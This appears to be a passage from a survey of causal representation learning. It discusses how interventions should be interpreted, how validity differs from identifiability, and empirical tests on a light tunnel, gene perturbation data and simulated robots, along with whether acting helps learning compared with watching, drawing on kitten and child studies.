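The simplest-action interpretation gives the answers that most people would want, but only because we chose a measure of simplicity that suits the room.

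### The total cholesterol example

Some variables cause trouble however carefully one chooses the arrows. The standard example, which Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines introduced in 2004, is total cholesterol. It is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, with different effects on the heart. Jørgensen and colleagues use a stylized version in which LDL and HDL are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and heart disease is a continuous score:

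heart disease = 2 LDL − HDL + noise.

A researcher who records only total cholesterol and heart disease finds a covariance of 2 − 1 = 1 between them. Total cholesterol has variance 2, so the best prediction of heart disease rises by 1/2 for each unit of total cholesterol. A model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease fits the passive data perfectly, and predicts the same rise when somebody intervenes on total cholesterol.

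| Action | Change in total cholesterol | Predicted change in heart disease | Actual change in heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Raise each by ½ | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Under the circular interpretation, only the action in the last row counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone. The actions in the other rows change the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease, so they count as interventions on both variables. None of the actions then contradicts the model, but a doctor who relied on it could harm patients.

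Under the perfect-only or single-node interpretation, raising LDL counts as an intervention on total cholesterol and refutes the model. The researcher can see this from the recorded values of total cholesterol and heart disease, without knowing that LDL and HDL exist.

Reversing the arrow doesn't help. The reversed model predicts that total cholesterol rises by 1/6 for each unit of heart disease, but raising LDL by ½ raises heart disease by 1 and total cholesterol by ½. Under the single-node interpretation, no causal model of these two variables is valid for interventions on both. The problem is the choice of variables, and splitting total cholesterol into its parts solves it.

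Sometimes the remedy is to merge variables instead. Another example from the same paper could describe a room with two identical heaters, where the temperature is the sum of their powers plus noise. An agent can set either heater or both. Under the single-node interpretation, setting both counts as setting only the first, so the model wrongly predicts that the second will vary as usual. Treating the total power as one variable solves the problem, because every action then changes only the total, and the temperature always responds to the total in the same way. Merging works here because the heaters have the same effect, whereas LDL and HDL have opposite effects.

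Cohen notes that defining each intervention as a change to the complete physical state would remove the ambiguity about total cholesterol, but says this is impractical for most scientific uses of causal models.

### Recovering the variables is not enough

Identifiability theorems concern the data that a learner has already seen, while validity concerns every action that somebody might take. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this difference with two latent variables, A and B, with an arrow from A to B. Each variable has variance 1 throughout.

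| Action | Mean of A | Mean of B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Action 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Action 1 is a perfect intervention on A, and action 2 is a perfect intervention on B. If the mixing function is linear and the learner has data from these two actions and from doing nothing, the theorem of Squires and colleagues applies. The learner recovers both variables, up to order and scale, and the arrow between them.

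Then somebody takes action 3. It gives A the same distribution as action 1 and leaves B dependent on A, so it counts as an intervention on A under both the perfect-only and the single-node interpretation. The model predicts a mean of ½ for B, but the actual mean is 1, so the model isn't valid even though the learner recovered everything the theorem guarantees.

Somebody has to observe B before it is obvious that action 3 changes both variables, and relabeling the action at that point repeats the circular interpretation. The relabeling may be harmless for a scientist explaining old data, but an agent deciding what to do needs the label before it acts.

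The agent could instead give each command it has tried a fixed label. Action 1 counts as an intervention on A, action 2 counts as one on B, and untried commands have no label. This avoids the circle by dropping the requirement that matching is enough. If the air conditioner is listed as an intervention on temperature, it keeps that label in the backwards model, which then fails. But a model with fixed labels can't predict the effects of untried actions, which was a main reason for wanting a causal model.

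To predict the effects of new actions, the agent has to assume something about all of its actions. Suppose every available action corresponds to a single-node intervention on the true variables. Then the true model is valid under the single-node interpretation, and so is every other version in the equivalence class of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which allows the variables to be relabeled and each one to be rescaled separately. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that none of these versions is more causal than another. An agent that has learned heater power in units it can't convert to watts can't predict what happens at 500 watts, but it can predict what happens when its own variable equals 3 and check that prediction.

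This assumption about the available actions is much stronger than anything in the theorems, because no training data can confirm it. A robot may learn its variables by pushing objects one at a time and later get a tray, which moves a cup and a saucer together. The assumption then fails, even though the training data are as good as before.

The gap affects how one should judge learned variables. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, say that researchers still don't understand well what makes such variables useful for later causal tasks, or how to evaluate them. Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a learner should look for an interpretation and a set of variables that together give a valid model, instead of trying to recover the "true" variables. Validity can't be the only goal, because a single variable that always equals 0 also has a valid model. They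 suggest further criteria, such as keeping most of the information in the images, having an available action for every intervention, and being useful for particular tasks.

Others doubt that a good causal model has to be valid in this sense. Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, considers systems that settle into an equilibrium. For some of them, one causal model is appropriate when somebody holds a variable fixed, and an incompatible model is appropriate when somebody lets it vary. Weinberger argues that a causal model can therefore be adequate even if it makes systematically false predictions about interventions on some of its variables. An agent could still use both models, but it would have to know which one applies to the action it is considering.

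### Starting from actions

The approaches so far start with a causal model and then determine which actions fit it. Another option is to start with what the agent can do.

Cohen treats an action as a transformation of the whole state of the world, produced by running a policy for some time. Let x be the map that reads off the model's variables from the state s. The model represents an action a correctly if

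x(a(s)) = a′(x(s)) for every state s,

where a′ is the model's version of a. In words, acting and then reading off the variables gives the same result as reading them off and then applying the model's version of the action. After the agent has acted, a process runs and produces an outcome, which the model also has to predict. Each policy has its own counterpart in the model from the start, so a mismatch counts against the model.

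Causal variables and mechanisms come later. Cohen's example is a robot that arranges dominoes, pushes one and waits for the rest to fall. In a long chain, the fall of the first domino predicts the fall of the tenth, but not if the robot removes the fifth. The fall of the ninth also predicts the fall of the tenth, and still does when the robot removes earlier dominoes or puts a barrier elsewhere in the chain. Cohen calls a prediction that holds under many other actions a mechanism. An action is a "surgical" intervention if it invalidates exactly one mechanism and installs a new one, which must also hold under other actions.

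This gives the agent predictions it can test. In a standard causal model, interventions on different variables have the same effect in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable overwrites an earlier one. A single graph may not be enough, since pushing a chain of dominoes from the other end reverses the graph's arrows.

Whether an action is surgical still depends on which variables and mechanisms the agent has chosen. Cohen's framework is also a sketch without a learning algorithm, so it describes what an agent should look for but not how to find it in images.

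Janzing and Garrido Mejia go further and define the arrows by the actions. The modeler first declares some actions elementary, and a graph is then correct if each of them changes the mechanism of exactly one variable. In the room, if turning the dial and running the air conditioner are elementary, the arrow must run from heater to temperature, because in the reversed graph each action would change both mechanisms. If turning the dial and opening the window at the same time were a single elementary action, neither graph would be correct.

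The definition suits cases in which nobody can say what an intervention would be. The hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so nobody can change one of them alone. If someone exercises more and works less, that could count as an intervention on exercise or on work. The person's intention may not settle which, because people don't always know their own motives. If we use a list of elementary actions, somebody has to decide which intervention the change counts as.

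Jørgensen and colleagues object that the definition is too strict in requiring an elementary action for every variable. Suppose a patient's age affects both treatment and recovery. A doctor can change the treatment, but not the patient's age or how recovery depends on age and treatment. A graph of these variables would not be correct under the definition, yet it is useful for predicting the effects of treatment because everything except treatment is stable.

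An agent could also learn from experience which actions count as which interventions. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, points out that an agent's basic actions are commands to its own body, and that it would be hard to program in which of these commands amount to "intervene on X". Lansdell argues that the agent should instead learn which sequences of actions produce targeted changes.

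Lansdell tested part of this idea in a simulated escape room, a five-by-five grid with buttons on three sides and a door on the fourth. In each trial, only one button opened the door. For 20 steps the agent could only watch a white object bounce around and occasionally hit the right button. It then had 10 steps to move a gray object to that button and on to the door, too few to try every button. After about 200,000 training trials, the agent succeeded in a high proportion of trials. It started from a random position each time, so it had to find its own route and couldn't just copy the white object's movements.

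The agent had learned that it could do with its own movements what the white object had done by accident. But Lansdell acknowledges that the experiment didn't test whether an agent can learn to manipulate one object without disturbing others. The single-target theorems rely on that ability. The agent also never produced an explicit causal model, so there was no model to check for validity.

*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) suggests that agents may need a separate intervention model that translates motor commands into interventions on causal variables. It also says that the best way to build such agents is still unclear. The intervention model's interpretation of the commands would be learned, and training it only to make the causal model's predictions correct would reintroduce the circularity.

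### The appeal to scientific practice

Working scientists rarely discuss interpretations, and one could argue that they don't need to. Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf write in a 2017 textbook that testing a causal model presupposes agreement about what a randomized experiment should look like. Scientists who agree on this know that a participant who takes up both smoking and exercise has spoiled the study, and they can usually tell before seeing the results.

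Jørgensen and colleagues accept that intuition is sometimes good enough for useful causal modeling, but they doubt that it can support causal representation learning, where nobody knows the variables in advance. People have no established practice for intervening on, for example, the third output of a neural network.

Knowing how a system is built can help, as it did with the air conditioner. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a box with several voltage meters and an equal number of knobs. Somebody who knows the wiring may be able to tell which knob acts on which voltage. But tracing the wires from the knobs to the voltages is the same kind of task as tracing the wires between the voltages, so one has to answer one causal question to settle another. This approach also doesn't work for a variable like a country's gross national product, which has no wires to trace.

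Defining interventions at a more detailed level has a similar problem. If an action counts as an intervention on temperature when it moves the air molecules in certain ways, we still need to know which actions count as interventions on the molecules. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this leads to an infinite regress unless some level is unambiguous. They give artificial neural networks as an exception. A researcher can set a single neuron's activation directly, and the program specifies which neurons influence which. Even the circular interpretation is harmless there, because the researcher has independent grounds for preferring one causal model.

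There is less agreement about larger changes to the same networks. Somebody who wants to make a language model more honest could train it on people's ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are two versions of one intervention. The 2026 revision of the paper adds a case in which one side of the dialogue is a language model. It proposes an experiment, a scientist carries it out, and the language model judges whether the result refutes a causal model. There is little reason to expect the two to share an unstated idea of what it means to intervene on B only, so they would need to state their interpretation.

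## Trials on real apparatus and biological data

Researchers usually test these methods on data they simulate to fit their own assumptions. Real data are harder to use because scoring a method requires the true values of the latent variables, which are rarely known.

### The light tunnel

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) avoids this problem by using a light tunnel, an optical instrument whose settings serve as the latent variables. The tunnel is a long box with a lamp at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, and a camera behind them. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters.

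Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the light settings, except where the image is overexposed. The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant. The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections off the filter frames reveal each angle separately. A small network trained on 5,000 labeled images explained 97.6% of the variance in the inputs, so the images contain the information needed to recover them.

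Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. The first, which they call contrastive, comes from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*. To match its theorem, they used software to draw the inputs from a linear Gaussian model and to shift the mean of one input in five of the six environments, a different one in each. The camera took 10,000 images in each environment.

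For comparison, they fed the same inputs to a simulator, a small neural network that produces noiseless images of the tunnel. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Images | Correlation with true inputs | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

The researchers gave each estimated graph the same number of arrows as the true graph, so every missing arrow comes with an extra one. A score of 2.0 therefore means one wrong arrow, and 7.6 means almost four. None of the 54 combinations of training settings they tried raised the average score for recovering the inputs above 0.36.

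Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise, and suggest that it may be unable to detect interventions reliably as a result. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own errors. The strength of this noise depends on the filter angles, so it isn't the simple additive kind that the theory could accommodate. But the simulator also blurs some of the fine reflections, so the real and simulated images differ in more than noise. Adding noise to the simulated images in steps would test the explanation.

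It is unclear whether the interventions cut each input off from its causes. Gamella and colleagues describe adding a constant to the target input's mean. If the input still depended on its causes, these were shift interventions, which can leave the arrows undetermined in a linear Gaussian system. *CIDER-FM* (2026), which reuses the benchmark's data, describes random assignments, which would cut the input off from its causes. The comparison in the table is valid either way, because the real and simulated images came from the same interventions.

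### The other two methods

The second method, multiview, compares different measurements of the same event and recovers the latent variables they share. It received the images, a set of readings that depend only on the lights, and a reading from an angle sensor on each filter. From the images and the light readings, it recovered the three colors fairly well. In the search over training settings, it typically explained about 80% of the variance in red, 70% in green and 90% in blue.

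The method typically explained 40% or less of the variance in the filters' angles when it compared images with angle sensor readings. This comparison should have been easier, since each sensor reports its filter's angle almost perfectly. The part of the network that processes images did not learn the angles, although the same network explained 99.3% of their variance when trained with labels. Results on simulated images were not much better.

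For the third method, CITRIS, which needs to know the intervention targets, Gamella and colleagues recorded a sequence of 100,000 steps. At each step, the computer either left the process alone or set one randomly chosen input to a random value. The variables that CITRIS assigned to an input explained only 9% of that input's variance on average, and 12% with simulated images. In both cases, variables assigned to one input could explain more than 60% of the variance in another. The researchers could not find the reason, but they suspect that a failure in one of CITRIS's many interacting parts can spread to the rest.

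### What the tunnel isolates

Gamella and colleagues say a method can fail because the data violate an assumption of the theorem or because training does not find the solution that the theorem guarantees. The contrastive method worked on simulated images but failed on real ones, which suggests that the real images violate an assumption about the mixing function. The other two methods failed on both, so training problems may be at least partly responsible.

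The computer chose all the interventions, and the contrastive method produced good results in one case and bad results in the other with the same interventions. So if a learner fails to recover a robot's joint angles from video, the robot's actions are only one possible cause. The same learner might have failed even with ideal interventions.

The tunnel can't show whether real variables have the causal structure that the theorems assume. The red light doesn't physically influence the blue one, so any dependence between them comes from the software that chooses the settings. The software also sets the red light directly, so nobody has to decide which action counts as an intervention on it. Gamella and colleagues stress that only failure on their test is informative, because a method that passes could still fail on a more complicated system. They tested only one method per family and favored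 methods with available code.

### Predicting double gene perturbations

A living cell has real causal structure, but nobody knows its true latent variables. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for soft interventions guarantees recovery of the graph but not of each variable separately. They tested their approach on data that Norman and others published in 2019. Norman's team had increased the activity of one or two of 105 genes in each cell, then measured the activity of thousands of genes. Measuring a cell destroys it, so no cell was measured both before and after the intervention.

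After processing, the data covered 5,000 genes in 8,907 unperturbed and 99,590 perturbed cells. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on the unperturbed cells and on cells with one targeted gene. They held out all 112 combinations of two targeted genes.

The model has 105 latent variables. For each single perturbation, it learns which latent variable shifts and by how much. To predict a double perturbation, it adds the two shifts,

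shift for genes A and B = (shift for A) + (shift for B),

and passes the result through the learned mechanisms and mixing function to generate simulated cells. Zhang and colleagues then compared each gene's average activity in the simulated cells with its average in the real ones. The table shows the R² scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Perturbation | All 5,000 genes | The 20 genes that changed most |
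|---|---|---|
| One gene, used in training | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Two genes, never seen in training | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The scores for all genes probably overstate the model's accuracy. If most genes barely respond to a perturbation, a model that predicted no change could also score well. The 0.88 is more informative. For some pairs, the model generated the wrong subpopulations of cells, perhaps because the effects of the two genes aren't simply additive.

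These prediction scores are weak evidence that the model found the true variables, because a model that mixes those variables can predict combined actions just as well, as in the heated room. The fitted model also combined linear mechanisms with shift interventions, so even its causal arrows may point the wrong way.

The evidence for the learned graph is weak too. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of latent variables to seven, ran the method several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. They report that two of its links, from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and to ETS2, agree with earlier findings. But the model assigned MAPK1 and ETS2 to the same latent variable, so the two links are the same arrow in the graph.

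### Robots that supply their own data

The trials that come closest to an acting agent use simulated robots. The BISCUIT and A-JEPA experiments compared learned variables with true ones, but neither measured how much worse the learned variables are when a robot's ordinary movements replace ideal interventions.

Kulkarni and colleagues made nearly ideal single-joint interventions on a simulated arm, but here too, this did not guarantee good recovery. With two cameras and independently sampled joint angles, the correlation between recovered and true angles ranged from 0.98 for the second joint to 0.63 for the third. They attribute the weak results to images that were hard to tell apart.

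In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) then let a controller move the same kind of arm. Their theorem concerns the active block, the set of latent variables that at least one action targets. If the block contains all the causes of its members, and the actions change the log density in enough different directions, the learner can separate the block from everything else. The actions may be soft and have several targets, but variables within the block can stay mixed with one another.

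The experiment went beyond what the theorem covers. It used six environments, one per joint, each with 4,000 movements. The controller moved one joint by at least 0.5 radians (29 degrees), while the targets for the others shifted by less than 0.05 radians. The learner received every frame but had no undisturbed data, so it compared the first half of each video with the second.

The learner encoded each pair of camera images as 32 numbers. A penalty based on the theorem favored putting whatever the actions changed into six of them. With the penalty, those six numbers explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% without it. All 32 numbers together explained 67% with the penalty and 77% without, so the penalty concentrated the information but lost some of it. These figures come from a single training run.

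This result doesn't show that the learner separated the joints, because all six belonged to the active block, and six thorough mixtures of the angles could score as well as six separate angles.

The same problem affects the one test in which Acartürk and colleagues made the actions less ideal. They had the controller move two joints in each environment and doubled the limit on the other joints' movements. The score hardly changed, but it could not have shown whether the joints had become harder to separate. Scoring each joint individually would make this a useful test. The rank condition still holds, because the pairs of joints form two copies of the earlier table for the dial, window and sleeve.

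In a different kind of trial, an agent uses a learned model to choose its own interventions. In *Surgical Interventions for Causal Exploration with LLM-Based Agents*, Mercier (2025) gave a BISCUIT model to a language-model agent in a simulated household and had the agent look for actions that would isolate one causal variable from another. The BISCUIT model's errors were concentrated in the parts of the scene that mattered most, so the agent missed most of these actions. An agent may therefore need a fairly good causal model before it can find the interventions that would improve that model.

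### Measuring the cost of non-ideal actions

To measure how much accuracy a learner loses because its actions are not ideal, researchers would need to change only the actions. Acartürk and colleagues compare independent poses with controller-driven video, but they also change the training objective and the score.

A better experiment would start with a setup in which the chosen method succeeds with ideal interventions. The contrastive method could start with the tunnel's simulator, but not with the tunnel's real images, on which it already fails. The robotic scenes in *CausalVerse* (2025), a simulated benchmark with known causal variables, might also be suitable if researchers can control the interventions. Researchers would then degrade one property of the interventions at a time, in small steps.

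| Property | Ideal starting point | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from causes | The target ignores its causes. | The target keeps more and more of their influence. |
| One target | Only one mechanism changes. | A second mechanism changes by increasing amounts. |
| Independence from the state | The new value is random. | The new value depends more and more on variables that are not its causes. |
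| Independent samples | Each movement supplies one image. | Each movement supplies more images. |

Acartürk and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effects of video from those of unintended joint movements. Taking one frame from each movement would help considerably, because it removes the dependence between neighboring frames but keeps the unintended movements.

The number of images, the camera, the network and the training procedure should stay fixed, and so should the size of the change in the target. Otherwise, a weaker cut might look harmful only because the intervention had become harder to detect. In the heated room, one could replace the clamp with

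Z₂ = 2 + αZ₁ + noise, with noise variance ¼ − α².

The temperature then has mean 2 and variance ¼ for every α between 0 and ½, and only its dependence on heater power changes with α. As with the open window, a learner that wrongly assumes a complete cut will recover a mixture, here Z₂ − αZ₁. The last column below shows the learner's error when someone asks it for an image of the room with the temperature held at 2 and heater power 1.5 above average.

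| α | Correlation of power and temperature under the clamp | Correlation of recovered and true temperature, undisturbed room | Error in degrees when temperature is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.60 |

The usual score barely falls, even when the clamp leaves temperature strongly dependent on heater power. The experiment should therefore also measure errors in the graph and in predictions for perfect interventions the learner has never seen.

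Running every step with both noisy and noiseless images would show whether noise makes imperfect actions more harmful. Researchers could then violate several assumptions at once, as a working robot does. The last step would be to test a physical arm on an ordinary task, using the true angles recorded by its joint sensors only for scoring.

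## What acting adds to watching

An identifiability theorem applies to a set of recorded data, regardless of who produced it. If one robot pushes cups around and another gets a complete copy of its images and motor commands, the theorem guarantees that both can recover the same variables. Acting can still help a learner by recording information that an onlooker would lack, such as the commands, or by causing events that would otherwise be missing from the data. People who expect agents to learn causal variables because they act usually cite animals, children or one of several theorems, and these cases differ in which kind of help they involve.

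### The paired kittens

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known animal experiment in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a lit, striped cylinder. One kitten in each pair was harnessed to a carousel and could walk. The other sat in a box on the opposite arm, which carried it along whenever the first kitten moved, so both saw much the same stripes sweep past.

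The active kittens learned to stretch out their paws when lowered toward a surface and to blink at an approaching object. On a visual cliff, a glass sheet over a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, they always stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens did not reach out or blink reliably and chose the two sides about equally often. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they behaved normally. The usual reading, given in Simply Psychology's student summary *Held and Hein (1963) Kitten carosel*, is that self-produced movement is crucial to visual development.

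Because the images were nearly the same, the design comes close to isolating the value of knowing one's own commands. Suppose an object shifts in the kitten's view by

m = s + o,

where s comes from the kitten's movement and o from the object's, and the two are independent with variance 1. A kitten that knows s can subtract it and find o exactly. A kitten that sees only m can do no better than to guess m/2, which leaves an error variance of ½. A real passive kitten is somewhat better off than this, because its inner ears register some of the motion.

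But a command the kitten knows may still change more than one hidden variable. Each step changed the kitten's distance from every stripe in view but did not change the stripes. Its new position also depended on its old one, so a step was not a perfect intervention on position. To support the single-target theorems, the experiment would have to show that the kittens had separate commands for separate variables, or enough different combinations of them. Held and Hein measured visually guided behavior, so a passive kitten might have seen the drop without knowing how to respond.

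Critics proposed other explanations. The passive kittens may have paid less attention because nothing they did made any difference. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that dark-reared kittens held in place could learn to avoid the drop if they had moving toys to watch. The passive kittens could also move their legs in the box. They may have learned that moving their legs doesn't change what they see, which would have left them worse off than if they had learned nothing.

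A follow-up by Hein, Held and Gower in 1970 partly answers the point about attention. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried, and later only the first eye could guide its movements. An inattentive kitten should have done badly with both eyes, although it might still have paid less attention while being carried. Hein also reported that kittens can't learn to reach for things by sight until they can walk by sight. Both results suggest that the kittens were learning how particular movements relate to particular views, which is useful to an agent but narrower than recovering the variables behind the images.

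### Children who take toys apart

Children's play offers better evidence about isolating variables. In *Where science starts* (2011), Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz showed preschoolers a toy that lit up when certain beads touched it. Some children saw every bead work, and others saw only half work. The children then received two beads snapped together, and the pair set off the toy. Those who had seen some beads fail were more likely to pull the pair apart and try each bead alone. When the beads were glued together, some children turned the pair on end so that only one bead touched the toy.

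In the terms of the earlier tables, placing the whole pair on the toy changes two variables at once, and the children found an action that changed only one. They did this mainly when they had a reason to, so they were not just fiddling at random.

Older children are less reliable when a system has more parts. In *All Other Things Being Equal* (1999), Zhe Chen and David Klahr asked children aged about seven to ten to test, for example, whether the steepness of a ramp affects how far a ball rolls. Many compared two ramps that also differed in surface or starting point. Explicit teaching improved their experiments considerably. So a learner's free play doesn't reliably provide single-target data, even when the apparatus makes such data easy to collect.

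In both studies, adults had already divided the apparatus into variables. A bead is a separate object and a ramp has a visible slope. The theorems start a step earlier, with a learner that has only pixels and doesn't know there are two beads. To support the stronger comparison, a study would have to show that children discover what the variables are better by acting than by watching someone else perform the same actions.

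### Does disentangling require interaction?

The title of a paper by Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, suggests that watching can never be enough. Their result is about a particular definition of a disentangled representation, which Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2018. It starts from transformations of the world that can be undone and combined, such as moving an object left or up. A representation f is disentangled if each kind of transformation changes only its own part of the representation, and if

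f(g · w) = g · f(w)

for every state w and transformation g. In words, transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code.

In the proof, a learner has an unordered pile of still images. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and one transformation changes it to the next color. The order could be red, green, blue or red, blue, green. Both orders produce the same pile of images, so the learner can't tell what the transformation does. To find out, the learner needs transitions, which are records of the form (image before, action, image after).

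The paper uses "interaction" to mean only this. The learner needn't choose the actions, since a log of somebody else's actions contains the same transitions. The theorem also leaves open whether the variables themselves can be found from stills, but they were in one of the experiments. A disc moved around a small world whose edges wrapped, so if it left at the top it came back at the bottom. A network trained only on stills learned the disc's two coordinates, up to scale. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then used transitions to train a second network that predicted how each action changed the coordinates.

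The researchers also wanted a representation in which every action is a linear map, which takes four numbers instead of two because each wrapped coordinate has to become a point on a circle. The network trained on still images left two of its four numbers unused, whereas a network trained on transitions learned all four. But the researchers had fixed in advance that left and right act on one pair of numbers and up and down on the other, so they supplied what the earlier theorems call the targets.

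### Factors that an agent can control separately

A related proposal defines the variables by what an agent can do. In *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), the agent learns K features of the image together with K policies, and tries to make policy k change feature k and nothing else. The training objective rewards selectivity,

|change in feature k| / (sum of the absolute changes in all features),

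averaged over what happens after an action. Selectivity is 1 when only feature k changes. In the simplest test, a small square moved on a grid of 12 by 12 pixels, and the features came to match its horizontal and vertical positions. An ordinary network trained to compress and reconstruct the images reproduced them just as properly but did not separate the two. The method still worked when as many as half the moves were skipped or replaced with random ones.

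This relies on an assumption that *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) states as a hypothesis: for some factors, there is a policy that changes the factor with minimal changes to the others. This resembles the single-target assumption, except that the agent has to find the actions itself. The square's world satisfies the hypothesis by design.

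In the heated room, the same objective can select the wrong variables. Suppose someone turns the dial up by 1 while the weather stays the same. The table compares the true variables with an alternative set that replaces temperature with temperature minus power, which equals the weather.

| Next image taken | Change in power and temperature | Selectivity of power | Change in power and weather | Selectivity of power |
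|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the room warms | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, −1 | ½ |
| After the room has warmed | 1, 1 | ½ | 1, 0 | 1 |

An air conditioner that lowers the temperature without affecting the heater has a selectivity of 1 for the second variable in either model, so the rival model scores better overall with the slower camera. A cause can't be changed for long without changing its effects, so the variables that an agent can control separately may be the independent noise terms rather than the causal variables.

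Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, turn the idea into a theorem by adding an action that does nothing. They use the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for color. The lamp may change by itself, so the learner compares what happens after each switch with what happens when nobody touches either. Formally, it takes the log ratio

log p(next image | image, action) − log p(next image | image, no action).

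As in the proof for the heated room, only the variables that the action affects remain in this ratio. The theorem guarantees component-wise identifiability if every variable responds to some action, if the new state's variables are independent given the old state and the action, and if each action affects at most one of the learned variables. The last condition depends on which solution training finds. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that their objective favors solutions that meet it. In three small simulated worlds, their method recovered the controllable variables from pixels and outperformed the alternatives.

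The learner trains on a stored log and doesn't act. It requires the probability that the agent chose each action in each state, because it corrects for the behavior policy with the ratio of the action's probability to the probability of doing nothing. In a state where the agent always acts, the probability of doing nothing is zero, so the ratio is infinite.

### Recovering the state by watching

How far can a learner get without any record of actions? In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, it sees pairs of images, such as two frames of a video, produced by latent variables that drift at random:

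z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η.

Here z and the fresh noise η are standard Gaussian, and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how similar the two states are. The learner minimizes how much the code h(z) changes from one image to the next, while keeping the overall distribution of codes standard Gaussian.

For N latent variables and N code numbers, the average squared change is

2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′)hᵢ(z)],

so the learner wants each number to be as strongly correlated as possible across the pair. The proof then works like that of Zhang, Guan and colleagues, because nonlinear features of the state are harder to predict than linear ones. A linear feature has correlation ρ across the pair, and a quadratic one only ρ². The best code is again a rotation of the true variables, possibly with a reflection.

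This uses neither commands nor interventions, and the mixing function can be nonlinear. The pairs provide the structure over time that is missing from the passive data in the impossibility results. The learner again gets no causal graph.

The assumptions are strict, though, because the latent variables must be independent and, in this theorem, drift at the same rate. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse result that, among worlds with independent variables, a steady distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian variables guarantee that every best code is linear. Nobody can check from images alone whether the true variables are Gaussian.

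The theory was tested on Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist, in two conditions with 100,000 pairs each. In one, software drew the two joint angles from the Gaussian model and rendered the images. In the other, the pairs came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm toward a goal. The scores are R² values for linear prediction, and a negative score means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average.

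| Pairs | Code predicted from the angles | Angles predicted from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trained policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | Shoulder 0.71, wrist −0.03 |
| Trained policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | Shoulder 0.80, wrist 0.78 |
| Trained policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | Shoulder 0.55, wrist 0.77 |

Goal-directed data gave clearly worse results, but at the best spacing a linear readout still recovered most of the variation in both joints. About half of the code's variance was not explained by a linear function of the angles (middle column).

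Neighboring frames fail for a reason that an approximate version of the theorem makes clear. If the learner's objective misses its optimum by δ, the bound on the nonlinear part of the error is

D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For δ = 0.001, D is about 0.01 when ρ = 0.95 but about 0.5 when ρ = 0.999. When two frames are almost identical, nearly every feature looks stable, so stability does little to steer the learner toward linear ones.

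In the Gaussian condition, software drew both poses and no arm explored, so the result does not show that random exploration beats purposeful action. The policy's data came from movement, and it also broke several assumptions at once. The wrist spent much of its time near two positions, the joints changed at different rates, and the shoulder often turned past a half-circle, where different angles give the same image. The test images in both conditions showed poses from the Gaussian distribution, so the encoder trained on the policy's data was tested on poses that were rare in its training data.

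The two encoders differ because of which poses their data covered and how the arm moved between them. Knowing one's own actions can't explain the difference, since neither encoder received any commands. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. An agent could explore this way, and someone who only watched the recordings would benefit as much.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

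Watching can also teach a learner how to act. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert that experiments before it pursues a goal. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the results and then chose the action that would raise a given variable the most. During training, the network only copied the expert's recorded choices.

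In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was either the best variable to change to raise E or lay on the path from that variable to E. The network discovered the new influence through its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules, such as repeating the action that had given E its highest value. In a version with ten variables, it learned to test only the five marked as relevant, even when it had never seen those five tested together.

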